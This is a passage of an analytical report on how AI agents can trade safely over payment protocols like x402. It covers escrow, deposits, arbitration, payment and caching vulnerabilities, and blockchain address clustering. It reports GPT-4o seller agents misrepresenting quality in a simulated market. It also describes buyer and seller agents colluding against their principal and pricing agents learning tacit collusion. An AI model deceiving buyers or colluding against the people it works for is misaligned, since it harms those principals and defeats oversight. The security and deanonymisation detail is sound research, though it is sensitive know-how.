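Two strangers on a network can't hand over money and goods at the same instant. One of them has to go first, and the other can then keep what it receives without completing its side. Adding more messages doesn't solve this, because there is always a last one. Dividing the trade into small pieces reduces the possible loss. A buyer who pays 0.10 USDC for each of 200 rows of data risks 0.10 USDC at a time instead of 20 USDC. This doesn't work for a report that is useless until it is complete.

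The alternatives are a third party that both sides trust to hold the money, or deposits that make stopping unprofitable. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a smart contract can be that third party, so the agents don't have to trust each other. The buyer pays into the contract, the seller submits a cryptographic proof that the work is complete, and the contract releases the money. *TessPay* (2026) similarly keeps funds locked until there is proof of execution.

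This is convincing for work that mathematics can check, such as a long calculation, but not for most of what the research firm buys. A contract can confirm that a file matches a fingerprint both sides agreed on, or that the seller ran a certain program, but it can't check whether a shipping price is correct. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' trades using evidence, argues that payment systems in general have the same limit, because a final payment does not establish that anyone delivered the service.

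Escrow also gives the buyer a chance to cheat. A buyer can copy the file, claim it was worthless and ask for a refund, and the seller can't take back the copy. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, the seller therefore puts down a deposit before starting work, and a buyer who wants to challenge the result has to match it. If automatic checks can't resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who loses the money. If the buyer doesn't challenge the work before the deadline, the contract treats it as satisfactory, so an intruder who delays the buyer's complaint past the deadline can save a dishonest seller from any penalty.

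### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the price is p, honest delivery costs the seller c, and the seller's deposit is d. A seller who cheats spends nothing on delivery. With probability q someone proves the cheating, in which case the seller loses the deposit and refunds the price.

An honest seller earns p − c. A cheat earns (1 − q)p − qd on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

q(p + d) ≥ c.

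If the price is 100 USDC, the seller's cost is 60 and there is a 50% chance of proving that a seller cheated, the deposit d must be at least 20. With a deposit of 20, an honest seller earns 40, and a cheat also earns 40 on average (50 from the sale minus 10 in lost deposits). The required deposit rises steeply as proof becomes less likely.

| Chance that cheating is proven | Smallest deposit for a price of 100 and a cost of 60 (USDC) |
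|---|---|
| 60% or more | 0 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 140 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 5% | 1,100 |

Proving that a seller cheated requires the buyer to notice the problem and complain, and the arbitrator to rule correctly. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance, the probability of proof, q, is only 0.8³, or about 51%. If the buyer is an agent that files its purchases without opening them, q is close to zero, and no realistic deposit is enough to deter cheating.

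The cost c also varies between sellers. A seller that already has the correct file saves almost nothing by withholding it. Sellers that never had the goods have the most to gain from not delivering, and such sellers made most of the extra earnings in BazaarBench.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o controlled both buyers and sellers. Sellers could attach a deposit to a claim about quality. A buyer who received worse goods than promised could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. Deposits reduced the deception and left the market better off overall, even after messages about financial trouble gave sellers a reason to cheat.

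The result supports the basic incentive, but the simulation leaves out the hardest part, which is detecting and proving poor quality. Simulated buyers learn the true quality as soon as they have bought something, and every justified challenge succeeds, so q in effect depends only on whether the buyer files a challenge.

### Arbitrators and evidence

Real arbitrators make mistakes. Let f be the chance that an honest seller loses a dispute anyway, including disputes that a dishonest buyer invents. The condition becomes

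(q − f)(p + d) ≥ c.

In the example, if f is 10%, the deposit has to rise from 20 to 50 USDC, and an honest seller's average profit falls from 40 to 25. If f is 20%, the deposit has to be 100 and the honest seller earns nothing. Above 20%, no deposit both deters cheats and leaves honest sellers a profit, so an arbitrator that is right most of the time may still not be accurate enough.

Arbitrators can also be dishonest. A seller facing a ruling against it stands to lose p + d, or 120 USDC in the original example, and would pay any bribe below that to avoid it. A larger deposit raises this limit, so with a deposit of 500 USDC the seller would pay up to 600. The arbitrator therefore needs something of its own to lose, such as a stake or a valuable stream of future cases.

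In some designs, another AI agent, called an evaluator, must approve the work before the escrow contract pays. The draft Ethereum standard ERC-8183 formalises this pattern. Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt it. The seller can bribe the evaluator, or one owner can secretly operate both. An attacker can also register many evaluators so that one is more likely to be assigned the case, or insert its own evaluator by getting a transaction in before the assignment. The buyer can prevent the last two attacks by naming the arbitrator in the signed commitment, as AESP does, if the escrow contract enforces that field. The buyer still has to know that the seller doesn't own the arbitrator.

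Evidence is often the weakest part. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines escrow with collateral, but the evaluator judges evidence submitted by the agent that did the work. A seller that would fake the work might also fake the evidence. In the research firm's case, it would be better for both sides to sign the file's fingerprint when it arrives, so neither can later substitute another file. Someone would then check a few randomly chosen prices against an independent source. The commitment should state in advance how many errors justify a refund.

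*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, but only for high-value commitments, and it notes that the process works at human speed. Paying a person to examine a dispute would cost too much for a 20 USDC purchase, let alone for the payments of under 10 cents that make up most x402 traffic. Buyers of cheap goods have to rely on small payments, quick checks and the seller's reputation.

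### Reputation and false identities

A good reputation works like a deposit. If a seller would lose future profits worth V once proven to have cheated, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when q(p + d + V) ≥ c. In the original example, a reputation worth 20 USDC could replace the deposit entirely.

But V can't exceed what it would cost the seller to start again under another name. A blockchain address is free, so a new seller with no history has nothing to lose. This is why reputation depends on persistent identity, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. A marketplace could require a registration fee or a deposit from each new seller, but either would also keep out some honest sellers.

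Established sellers can cheat too. A seller might build a good record on hundreds of 1 USDC sales and then cheat on a few 100 USDC sales. It might also cheat when it is about to leave the market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left. Ratings also take time to appear, so a seller can cheat many buyers before the first complaint is visible. The firm could protect itself by judging a seller only on sales of similar size and by limiting how much it buys before it has checked the previous delivery.

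A seller on x402 can fake a sales history by paying itself from other wallets. Based on the totals that Ling, Zhou and colleagues reported, the gas for 1,000 fake sales would cost about $2.60, and the facilitator would pay it. A count of past sales is therefore almost no evidence that a seller is honest unless the buyers are known to be independent.

### When two agents collude

Deposits and arbitration depend on the buyer complaining. If the buyer's agent works with the seller, q is zero and no deposit is large enough. An intruder who controls the research firm's agent could agree to pay a listed seller 100 USDC for a file worth 20. Both agents would sign the commitment, the gate would approve the price and the buyer's agent would confirm delivery. Five such deals a day would cost the firm 400 USDC more than the files were worth, and every record would look normal. Wang acknowledges that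 AESP's gate examines each agent separately and can't detect this collusion.

Sellers can also collude against an honest buyer. If the buyer's agent compares three quotes and one owner is behind all of them, the cheapest may still be far too high. Sellers' agents might even collude without an agreement. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* cites an experiment in which agents that met repeatedly in an auction learned to do this.

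To detect either kind of collusion, the firm needs information that doesn't come from the agent or the seller. A staff member could request an occasional quote directly from a supplier they know to be independent, and open a few of the files the agent has bought. They should choose the files without relying on the agent.

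## Failures between payment and service in web payments

A buyer can pay for a file and never receive it even if the seller is honest. In x402, a web server can release a file within milliseconds, but a payment takes seconds to reach the blockchain and longer to become final. A released file cannot be recalled, so when delivery or payment happens without the other, someone loses money, usually the seller.

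### From request to release

Suppose the research firm's agent buys its 20 USDC file of shipping prices over x402. The purchase has six steps:

1. The agent requests the file from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and quotes an amount, token, blockchain, recipient and expiry time.
3. The agent signs a payment on those terms and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
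4. The server asks the facilitator to verify the payment, which moves no money.
5. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits it to the blockchain and reports the result.
6. The server releases the file.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's documentation. Some servers release the file straight after step 4 to give the buyer a faster reply, which means they extend credit to someone they don't know. Circle warns in its documentation that a valid verification does not guarantee settlement, because its service checks the buyer's balance and the payment's one-time number only at settlement.

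### Four properties and what they assume

Li and colleagues define four properties that a secure x402 system should have, except with negligible probability:

- **Authorisation soundness:** the server releases a resource only if the payment for it becomes final.
- **Payment–service correspondence:** the number of releases equals the number of settled payments.
- **Replay resistance:** a signed payment that has already obtained a resource cannot obtain it again.
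- **Facilitator atomicity:** the facilitator never reports a payment as final before it has k confirmations.

The first and third protect the seller, who also relies on the fourth. Only the second protects the buyer, and releasing a useless file still satisfies it.

The theorem on confirmations described earlier gives the first property to a seller that waits for confirmations, if the facilitator is honest. Another theorem covers a seller that doesn't wait. If the blockchain reverses a payment with probability p, the chance that the seller releases the file without being paid is at least p × Pr(T > Δ). Here T is the time the blockchain takes to include the payment and Δ is the time until the release, both measured from when the facilitator submits the payment.

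The theorem on replay requires the server to record each payment and its resource in one uninterrupted step before releasing the resource. The server must also keep that record for a fixed period and reject any payment whose timestamp differs from the current time by more than W. Under these conditions, no replay can succeed while the record exists.

Li and colleagues argue that the timestamp check catches later replays too, as long as the record lasts longer than W. But this assumes that the buyer dates the payment honestly. If W is five minutes and the record lasts six, a buyer could date a payment five minutes ahead and reuse it at minute seven. Keeping records for at least 2W would prevent this.

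The model assumes that servers follow the protocol, so none of these theorems covers a seller that takes the research firm's 20 USDC and deliberately sends nothing.

### How long the seller should wait

If the probability of a reversal after k confirmations falls as e^(−ak), a seller who wants a risk of at most r needs at least ln(1/r)/a confirmations. With an illustrative a of 0.8 and a target risk of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.21/0.8 ≈ 11.5, which rounds up to 12 confirmations. Base adds a block about every two seconds, so the seller waits about 24 seconds.

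Li and colleagues also recommend 12 confirmations for resources worth over $10, with the same target. For resources worth less than $1, they recommend three confirmations and a target of 1 in 100. No single value of a produces both confirmation counts. If a is 0.8, three confirmations leave a 9% risk, and the seller needs six to meet the 1 in 100 target. If a is high enough for three to meet that target, six would meet the stricter one, rather than the recommended 12. The paper reports no measured value of a for Base, so these recommendations are best treated as rules of thumb.

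In experiments with honest facilitators, up to 5.18% of releases went unpaid when the server didn't wait. This figure mostly reproduces the 5% reversal probability set for the experiments, so it is not an estimate for real traffic. The experiments found no natural reversals on Base's test network. With a dishonest facilitator that approved everything, every release could go unpaid.

Failed settlements are probably a bigger practical risk than reversals. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2% of x402 settlement transactions on Base failed in late 2025. More than half failed because the authorisation had already been used or cancelled, and most of the rest because the buyer had too little money. Some may have been harmless retries, and the ledger doesn't show whether the seller had already provided the service. But a seller that provides the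 service after verification, without waiting for settlement, is exposed to all of these failures.

### Copied payments and cached files

A web server can release a resource many times for one signed payment, even though the blockchain accepts that payment only once. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one signed payment to a live service on a test network. In the worst round, the server released the resource 248 times for a single payment of $0.001. An honest buyer's software could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by retrying a slow request.

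A cache, which stores copies of a website's responses for later visitors, can also give a paid file to people who haven't paid. When Li and colleagues turned on caching in nginx, a common web server, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the paid file. One live test service leaked paid content in the same way. In the nginx test, no unpaid request received the file once the seller's server added a standard instruction to each response telling caches not to store it. None of the three software development kits (SDKs) they audited added this instruction automatically.

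### Payments that buy nothing

In the failures above, the buyer gets at least what it paid for. A buyer can also pay and receive nothing if a third party copies the signed payment on its way to the server, for example at a proxy that decrypts the traffic, and submits it before the facilitator does. Li and colleagues did this on a test network. The payer was charged 0.0001 test USDC, the facilitator's attempt failed because the payment's one-time number had already been used, and the server refused to release the resource.

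The attacker makes no money from this, because the signature fixes the recipient. The seller has been paid, so an honest seller could check the ledger and still send the file. But the agent may treat the refusal as a new request for payment and sign again. The research firm's policy gate would approve 25 such payments of 20 USDC before the daily budget ran out.

These failures can also happen without an attacker. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues) describes a facilitator that stops waiting and reports a failure while the payment is still pending. If the blockchain then confirms the payment, the buyer has paid but the facilitator's records show no payment.

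### Five invariants and three layers

Ling and colleagues organise their analysis around five invariants, which are conditions that should hold in every purchase:

1. Each delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller.
2. The payment covers the price.
3. The signature applies to one particular resource.
4. Each signed payment works only once.
5. The seller starts costly work only after the payment is confirmed or the money is locked.

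The first four overlap with the properties Li and colleagues define, although the second and third are more explicit about what the buyer agreed to. The fifth is new and matters most for AI services, where a seller can lose money on computing even if it never releases the result.

They also assign each flaw to a layer, which shows who has to fix it. A protocol flaw affects every implementation that follows the specification. A different SDK could avoid an SDK flaw, and a seller could avoid a deployment flaw without changing its SDK.

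| Flaw | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A payment for one resource buys another at the same price | Protocol | Worked in 100 of 100 rounds |
| Simultaneous copies of one payment each get a response | SDK | Two deliveries for one payment in 6% of 50 rounds |
| Many requests share one spending allowance | Protocol | 98% of the value delivered went unpaid |
| Requests arrive faster than the facilitator will settle them | Deployment | 87% of the value delivered went unpaid |
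| The price ignores hidden computing | Deployment | No price based only on visible output avoids the problem |

The first flaw doesn't reduce the seller's income, but a buyer could use it to get around stock limits or access rules. It may be widespread, since 38% of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's catalogue offered several resources at the same price, though this measures exposure rather than actual attacks.

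The second result, at most two deliveries from 20 simultaneous copies, is much milder than the 248 releases that Li and colleagues obtained. The two teams tested different services, so whether a replay succeeds seems to depend heavily on how the seller and facilitator set up their software.

The third and fourth flaws affected a service that used x402's "upto" scheme, in which the buyer signs a maximum payment and the seller charges for actual use. In one test, 50 simultaneous requests each passed a check against the same one-cent allowance. The service delivered 4.7 cents' worth of AI output and collected about a tenth of a cent. Only 39 listed resources used the scheme, but it suits AI services whose costs are unknown in advance.

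An allowance can also cost the buyer money. Someone who copies a $1.00 authorisation for a service that charges one cent per call could make up to 99 further calls at the buyer's expense. The attack worked in all ten trials.

### Hidden computing

The fifth flaw arises because many AI models produce hidden reasoning that the seller pays for and the buyer never sees. Suppose an answer normally costs the seller 1 cent to produce, but 9 cents when an attacker words the question to provoke more reasoning. If the visible answer is the same, so is any price based on it. If that price is 1 cent, the seller loses 8 cents per attack, and if it is 9 cents, honest buyers pay nine times the cost of their answers. At 3 cents, honest buyers still pay three times the cost, and the seller recovers only a third of the cost of an attack.

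Ling and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an attacker can provoke up to Θ times as much hidden text as visible text, either the honest buyer's overpayment or the seller's shortfall must be at least a factor of √(1 + Θ).

Their estimates of how far an attacker can inflate costs range from 35 to 3,213 times, but these include the cost of a longer visible answer, which a seller that charges by length would be paid for. Their estimates of Θ itself, taken from published research, range from 1.2 to 14.3, so the unavoidable factor is only about 1.5 to 3.9. The cost-inflation estimates are more relevant to services that charge a fixed price per request, as nearly all the AI services in the catalogue did.

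### Proposed fixes and Coinbase's response

Li and colleagues propose that the buyer's signature name both the resource and the facilitator allowed to submit the payment. They recommend that servers record each payment before releasing anything, either wait for enough confirmations or reserve the buyer's money first, and stop caches from storing paid responses. They also recommend that catalogues check sellers' listings. Ling and colleagues recommend similar changes, and suggest that AI services hold back their output until the payment settles. Naming the facilitator would help the buyer most, because a third party could no longer submit a copied payment.

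Li and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but their paper records no reply. Ling and colleagues reported four of their flaws to Coinbase in November 2025. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators and found that every one broke at least one of eight security rules. Coinbase and two other operators responded, and by February 2026 they had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

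The protocol has changed since, but mostly through extensions. x402's documentation now describes a payment identifier that lets a buyer retry safely, and signed receipts that could serve as evidence in a dispute. Such extensions are optional and leave the core payment flow unchanged, according to x402's *Extensions Overview*. According to a comparison published by MPP, a rival protocol, the scheme and extensions in use determine whether an x402 payment is tied to a particular request.

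Some fixes apply to only part of the system. In March 2026, developers added a 120-second check for duplicate settlements on Solana, which Ling and colleagues consider a partial solution. In its audit *Coinbase x402*, the security company Cantina found that an outsider could interfere with settlement in the contract for "upto" payments, and it lists the problem as fixed. Li and colleagues found that this contract checks who submits a payment, but that a related contract for exact amounts does not.

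### Who bears the loss

The table shows who loses in each case, using the 20 USDC file where the amount is fixed. It assumes nobody corrects the mistake.

| Failure | Seller's loss | Research firm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The seller releases the file before the payment is final | The price of the file | None |
| Someone reuses one payment | The price of each extra copy | None |
| A cache gives away the file | Later sales | None, unless the file was confidential |
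| Requests exceed an allowance or settlement limit | Unpaid computing | None |
| A third party submits the payment first | None | 20 USDC |
| The facilitator wrongly reports a failure | None | 20 USDC |
| Someone copies a spending allowance | None | Up to the signed maximum |
| A reply gets lost and the agent pays again | None | 20 USDC per extra payment |

Two official GitLab security notices, *x402 SDK vulnerable in outdated versions in resource servers for builders* (2025) and *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026), describe flaws that affected sellers' servers but did not directly affect users' keys or funds. A firm that only buys could reasonably have given both a low priority, while a seller needed to update its software quickly.

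*Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token Balances* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that a malicious seller could exploit to take the full balance of an agent that signed payments automatically. Developers have patched the flaw. A working policy gate would have limited each such payment by the research firm to 100 USDC.

Limits on individual payments are not enough to protect a buyer from repeated charges. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the spending controls Cloudflare announced for agents apply to single payments, not to sequences of payments. An agent that pays 20 USDC again after every failed request could stay within such a limit each time.

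Some of the seller's defences also shift risk to the buyer. If the server settles the payment before releasing the file, the seller no longer risks releasing it unpaid, but a crash after settlement can leave the buyer without the file. Strict replay protection makes this worse by blocking retries. A buyer whose connection drops can safely resend the same signed payment, because the blockchain will not charge it twice, but a server that rejects every repeated payment will refuse the request and the buyer won't get the file it paid for.

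The payment identifier can resolve this conflict if both sides support it. Crypto APIs' *x402 merchant facilitator* describes a service that uses the identifier to recognise a retry and settle the payment only once. The server also has to release the original file a second time, which the strict definition of replay resistance forbids. If a seller doesn't support the identifier, the research firm's agent should look for its first payment on the ledger before it signs another.

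## On-chain observers and the linking of payments

An on-chain observer reads the public ledger but does not move the research firm's money. Wang assumes that the observer sees every transaction and tries to trace the agent's payments to one identity or to the vault (the principal's main wallet).

The observer may want to know whether two payments have the same payer, which wallet the money came from, or who owns that wallet. The owner's name is the most damaging of these, because it exposes everything else the ledger holds about the firm. A rival that noticed new daily payments to a seller of port data could guess what the firm would publish next. A public balance could also cost the firm money, because it reveals much the same information as a budget. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, sellers who learned a buyer's budget moved their price toward it.

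### Unlinkability as a guessing game

Kovács and Seres (2023), in *Anonymity Analysis of the Umbra Stealth Address Scheme on Ethereum*, define unlinkability for recipients through a game. An observer picks a sender and two possible recipients, and the sender pays one of the two at random. A coin toss then decides whether a second payment goes to the same recipient or the other one. The observer studies the blockchain and guesses whether both payments went to the same recipient. Payments are unlinkable if no observer with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

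The same game works for payers. The observer sees two payments, which are equally likely to have one payer or two, and its advantage is

Adv = Pr[correct guess] − 1/2,

which runs from 0 for blind guessing to 1/2 for certainty. Suppose the observer can prove common ownership for a fraction q of the pairs that have it, and never matches two strangers. It answers "same" when it has proof and "different" otherwise. It is then right about every pair of strangers and a fraction q of the rest, so Adv = q/2.

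The coin-toss game makes linking payers look easier than it is, because almost all pairs of payers on a real ledger are unrelated. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying wallets in their study of x402 payments on Base, which form about 120 billion pairs. A rule that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 120,000 false links. An observer can therefore do very well in the game and still produce a list of matches that is mostly wrong.

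### Clustering addresses

The basic method for linking payments is older than Ethereum. In *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, Reid and Harrigan (2011) described the attacker's task as finding all the keys that each user controls, then linking outside information to that user. They applied this method to an alleged theft of bitcoins worth about half a million dollars.

Payments from the same address are already linked. To link different addresses, Bitcoin analysts rely mainly on common inputs. A transaction can spend money from several addresses but needs a signature for each, so one person probably holds all the keys. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, grouped addresses by such evidence and then bought goods and services to find out which businesses controlled them, since a single purchase could identify the owner of a whole group.

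*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) attributes much of the method's success to address reuse and to owners merging funds unnecessarily. But the method can group strangers' addresses together, because several people can build one transaction jointly. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters could lead to false convictions. Error rates are hard to measure because researchers seldom know who really owns an address. In one exception, a flaw in a wallet program let a researcher check clusters against the true contents of 37,585 wallets.

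Analysts can't use common inputs to link accounts on Ethereum or Base, because an ordinary transaction there has one sending account. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) starts from this difference. Analysts use other traces instead, and *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) summarises three that Friedhelm Victor proposed: deposit addresses, airdrops (giveaways of tokens) and token allowances. For example, an exchange usually gives each customer their own deposit address, so two wallets that pay into the same one probably belong to the same customer.

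Transaction fees can also link a new account to its owner. The account cannot send a transaction until it holds some ETH for gas, and the owner often sends that ETH from an account they already use. x402 removes this link because the facilitator pays the gas. However, the new account still needs USDC before it can buy anything, and the transfer that supplies it can reveal the owner just as easily.

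Timing, amounts and counterparties are weaker evidence individually, but they can be strong in combination. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 999 that two payments from new addresses share a payer. Both happen within a minute of 09:00, which is 10 times more likely if one firm made both. Both are for 20 USDC (20 times more likely), and both go to a little-used seller (50 times more likely). If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 10,000, to about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of a common payer. But they may well not be independent, since a seller that charges all its customers 20 USDC at 09:00 would produce all three clues even when the payers are different.

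### What x402 payments reveal

x402 payments are not labelled as x402 on the ledger, so Ling and colleagues identified them by combining the event that USDC records for a signed authorisation with a list of 30 known facilitators. The facilitator appears as the transaction's sender, but the event also includes the account that signed, so observers can see the real payer.

Sellers are even easier to identify. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base that shared only 811 recipient addresses, and each listing gives the seller's web host. An observer can therefore look up many of the firm's suppliers without buying anything. The ledger doesn't show which file the firm bought, although the price may narrow it down.

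The study also shows that using many addresses can give little protection. One operator, lnpay, put 10,000 USDC into a funding account and sent identical sums of 40 or 50 USDC to 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which returned 98% of the money to the funding account. It took the 112 largest paying wallets on Base to account for more than half of all x402 payments, but only the three largest operators once wallets were grouped by operator. Timing also linked some operators' wallets. For example, three wallets that had been paying themselves stopped within two seconds of one another.

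These operations were conspicuous, so a small buyer would probably be harder to trace. Ling and colleagues also stress that a shared funder does not prove a shared owner, because a wallet company may fund many customers' agents from one account. The firm could use such a company to make itself harder to identify on-chain, though the company would know who the firm was.

But the firm would be hiding among fewer than 491,587 wallets. Of the 457,400 payers that the study could not assign to a cluster, a statistical model flagged 88% as behaving like manufactured traffic, which leaves about 56,000. The model learned from human judgements, which may reflect stereotypes about what fake traffic looks like. A payment of 20 USDC would also stand out, since most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents.

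### Recognising an agent

Some agents publish their identity in public registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each entry has a public owner and a payout wallet, which is the owner's address unless the owner changes it. A linked file can list the agent's web services and its identities on other blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) traced 746 registered identities to 605 distinct wallets and measured the wallets' activity over seven months, with no need for clustering.

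Ownership of registered agents is concentrated, which makes it easy to see one owner's agents together. On Ethereum, 1% of the owning wallets hold 58.5% of them. Most entries reveal little, though. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of entries, depending on the chain, had a valid file with a live service.

The research firm's agent only buys, so it can stay out of the registries, but the choice is harder for an agent that sells. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, wallet authority and past behaviour. This would help a buyer decide whether to trust the agent, but it would help an observer just as much.

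Behaviour could also link an agent's new address to its old one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes detecting tampering by keeping a behavioural fingerprint of each agent, for example a response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. Of these, only the size of the trades is visible on the ledger. *Know Your Intent* (2025), which uses language models to infer the purpose of transactions, lists further clues such as gas prices and the number of transactions an account has sent. Neither would reveal much about an x402 buyer, because the facilitator sends the transaction and sets the gas price.

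An address labelled "AI agent" in a database may not be run by a language model. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) puts 10,007 Ethereum addresses in its agent class, but the largest groups in that class include exchange routers, trading bots and automated investment strategies. The paper is evidence that software can sort automated accounts, but it does very little to show that an observer could pick out one run by a language model.

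### Single-use addresses

AESP's strictest privacy setting gives the agent a new address for every transaction. The software computes each address from one secret using HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, which takes a secret and a label and returns a key that looks random:

keyᵢ = HKDF(secret, labelᵢ).

The label contains the agent's identifier, the direction of the payment, a sequence number and a unique transaction number, so no two transactions share a label. The address is then derived from the key in the usual way.

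If the secret is unpredictable enough (128 bits in Wang's design), anyone without it should be unable to tell HKDF's outputs for different labels from independent random values. Independent random addresses contain no information about a common owner, so an observer who could win the guessing game from the addresses alone could also tell HKDF's outputs from random values, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. But anyone who steals the secret can recompute every address and spend from it.

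AESP also has two weaker settings. In one, the agent pays from the vault. In the other, it uses one address for each blockchain and direction, so all its outgoing payments on Base would have the same sender.

Wang states that an observer links an address to the vault as soon as the vault supplies its fees or receives its funds. For a buyer, this can happen before the agent buys anything, because a new address is empty and needs funds first. If the vault sends it 20 USDC for a purchase, that transfer links the two on the ledger.

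### Twenty payments from twenty addresses

Suppose the firm avoids that mistake by withdrawing 25 USDC from an exchange to each of 20 new addresses. The exchange serves many customers from the same account, so the withdrawals don't reveal the firm's name. The agent pays 20 USDC from each address, and AESP then consolidates the remaining 5 USDC from each into the vault.

By default, the time between consolidation runs is 4 × (0.7 + 0.6r) hours, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, so runs are 2.8 to 5.2 hours apart. If five addresses are ready for each run, the observer's knowledge grows as follows.

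| Runs completed | Hours since the start | Addresses linked to the vault | Pairs of payments linked, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 5.2 | 5 | 10 (5%) |
| 2 | 5.6 to 10.4 | 10 | 45 (24%) |
| 3 | 8.4 to 15.6 | 15 | 105 (55%) |
| 4 | 11.2 to 20.8 | 20 | 190 (100%) |

The percentage in the last column is q for two of the firm's payments picked at random. The observer's advantage from these links therefore rises from about 0.03 after the first run to 0.5 after the fourth. If all 20 addresses were ready at once, AESP would send four batches of five, with random gaps of 10 to 60 minutes between batches. The observer would then have every link within three hours of the first batch.

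The random timing hardly helps, because an observer can see where the money went. AESP also shuffles the addresses before each run, which hides the order in which the software created them but not their common destination. A payment that was anonymous when made stops being anonymous once its remainder reaches the vault, and the ledger keeps the evidence indefinitely.

Wang acknowledges all this and suggests consolidating to fresh addresses, using a mixer, or spending the remainders directly. AESP implements none of these remedies. The firm could also put exactly 20 USDC in each address, so that there would be no remainders to consolidate.

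Many people have made the same mistake. Kovács and Seres studied Umbra, a service that gives recipients a new address for each payment, and found that most users withdrew several payments to one address. On the Arbitrum network, this reduced the uncertainty about who had received a payment from 13.36 bits to 8.86, which is equivalent to going from about 10,500 equally likely candidates to about 465. One user there had collected 481 payments in a single address.

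Wang plans to test AESP on 1,000 simulated transactions, with and without the timing and shuffling measures, but has not reported any results. The simulated observer would look for common inputs and payments close together in time. A good result would be weak evidence that AESP protects against an observer who also uses amounts, sellers or the source of funds. On Base, the search for common inputs would find almost nothing.

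### Observers who know more

The ledger does not contain the firm's name, but a seller may have it from an order. Even without the name, a seller could identify the kind of agent visiting its website, though not necessarily the agent's owner. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that websites can tell different AI web agents apart by their technical and behavioural traces.

A facilitator sees payments to many sellers. The largest handles 64% of x402 payments on Base, according to Ling and colleagues. In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) warns that each payment request also gives the facilitator the web address of the purchase, a description of it and a reason for it, any of which may contain a customer's name or email address. Stantchev argues that EU data-protection law requires an agreement between the agent's operator and the facilitator, and says most deployments have none.

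Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details before a request leaves the agent, and tested it on 2,000 synthetic requests. About 97% of the items it flagged were personal details, and its overall score implies that it caught about 83% of those present. It took less than 6 milliseconds for 99% of requests. A filter like this may keep a name out of the logs, but the web address can still show what the firm bought.

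Some intermediaries can infer the purpose of a purchase without seeing the payment. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an honest-but-curious tool server. Its operator sees each tool's description, the inputs the agent sends and the results, but not the user's request to the agent. A language model analyses each call in turn and combines its conclusions into a guess at that request. The guess matched the user's intent in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

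Other language models judged the matches, and the test assumed that one operator saw all the calls for a request. A firm that spread its calls over several companies would reveal less to each. But a query about freight rates from Rotterdam to Santos would still reveal something about the firm's plans to the tool server's operator, whichever address the payment came from.

| What the observer has | One address for everything | 20 addresses before consolidation | 20 addresses after consolidation |
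|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger | All payments and the balance, but no name | 20 payments with no certain link | All 20 payments and the vault, but no name |
| The ledger and one seller's customer list | The firm's whole history, with its name | That seller's sales to the firm | The firm's whole history, with its name |
| The ledger and a facilitator's logs | What the firm bought, and perhaps its name | The purchases whose details contain the same name or account | What the firm bought, and perhaps its name |
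| A tool server's records | The purpose of the requests it handled | The same | The same |

Consolidation does the most harm in the second row, where one invoice from one seller is then enough to link the firm's name to all 20 payments.

### Stealth addresses

A stealth address hides who receives a payment. In Umbra's scheme, the recipient has two secret numbers, a viewing key v and a spending key s, and publishes vG and sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. A payment then works in three steps:

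1. The sender picks a random number r and computes c = H(r·vG), where H is a hash function.
2. The sender pays the address that belongs to the public key cG + sG, and publishes rG.
3. The recipient computes H(v·rG), which equals c because both sides have multiplied G by r and v. The private key for the new address is c + s, which only the recipient can compute.

Umbra payments go to addresses that look random to an observer. Without breaking the cryptography, Kovács and Seres still found the probable recipient of 48.5% of Umbra payments on Ethereum, 25.8% on Polygon, 65.7% on Arbitrum and 52.6% on Optimism. In nearly all these cases, the recipient had withdrawn the money to the address they had used to register with Umbra.

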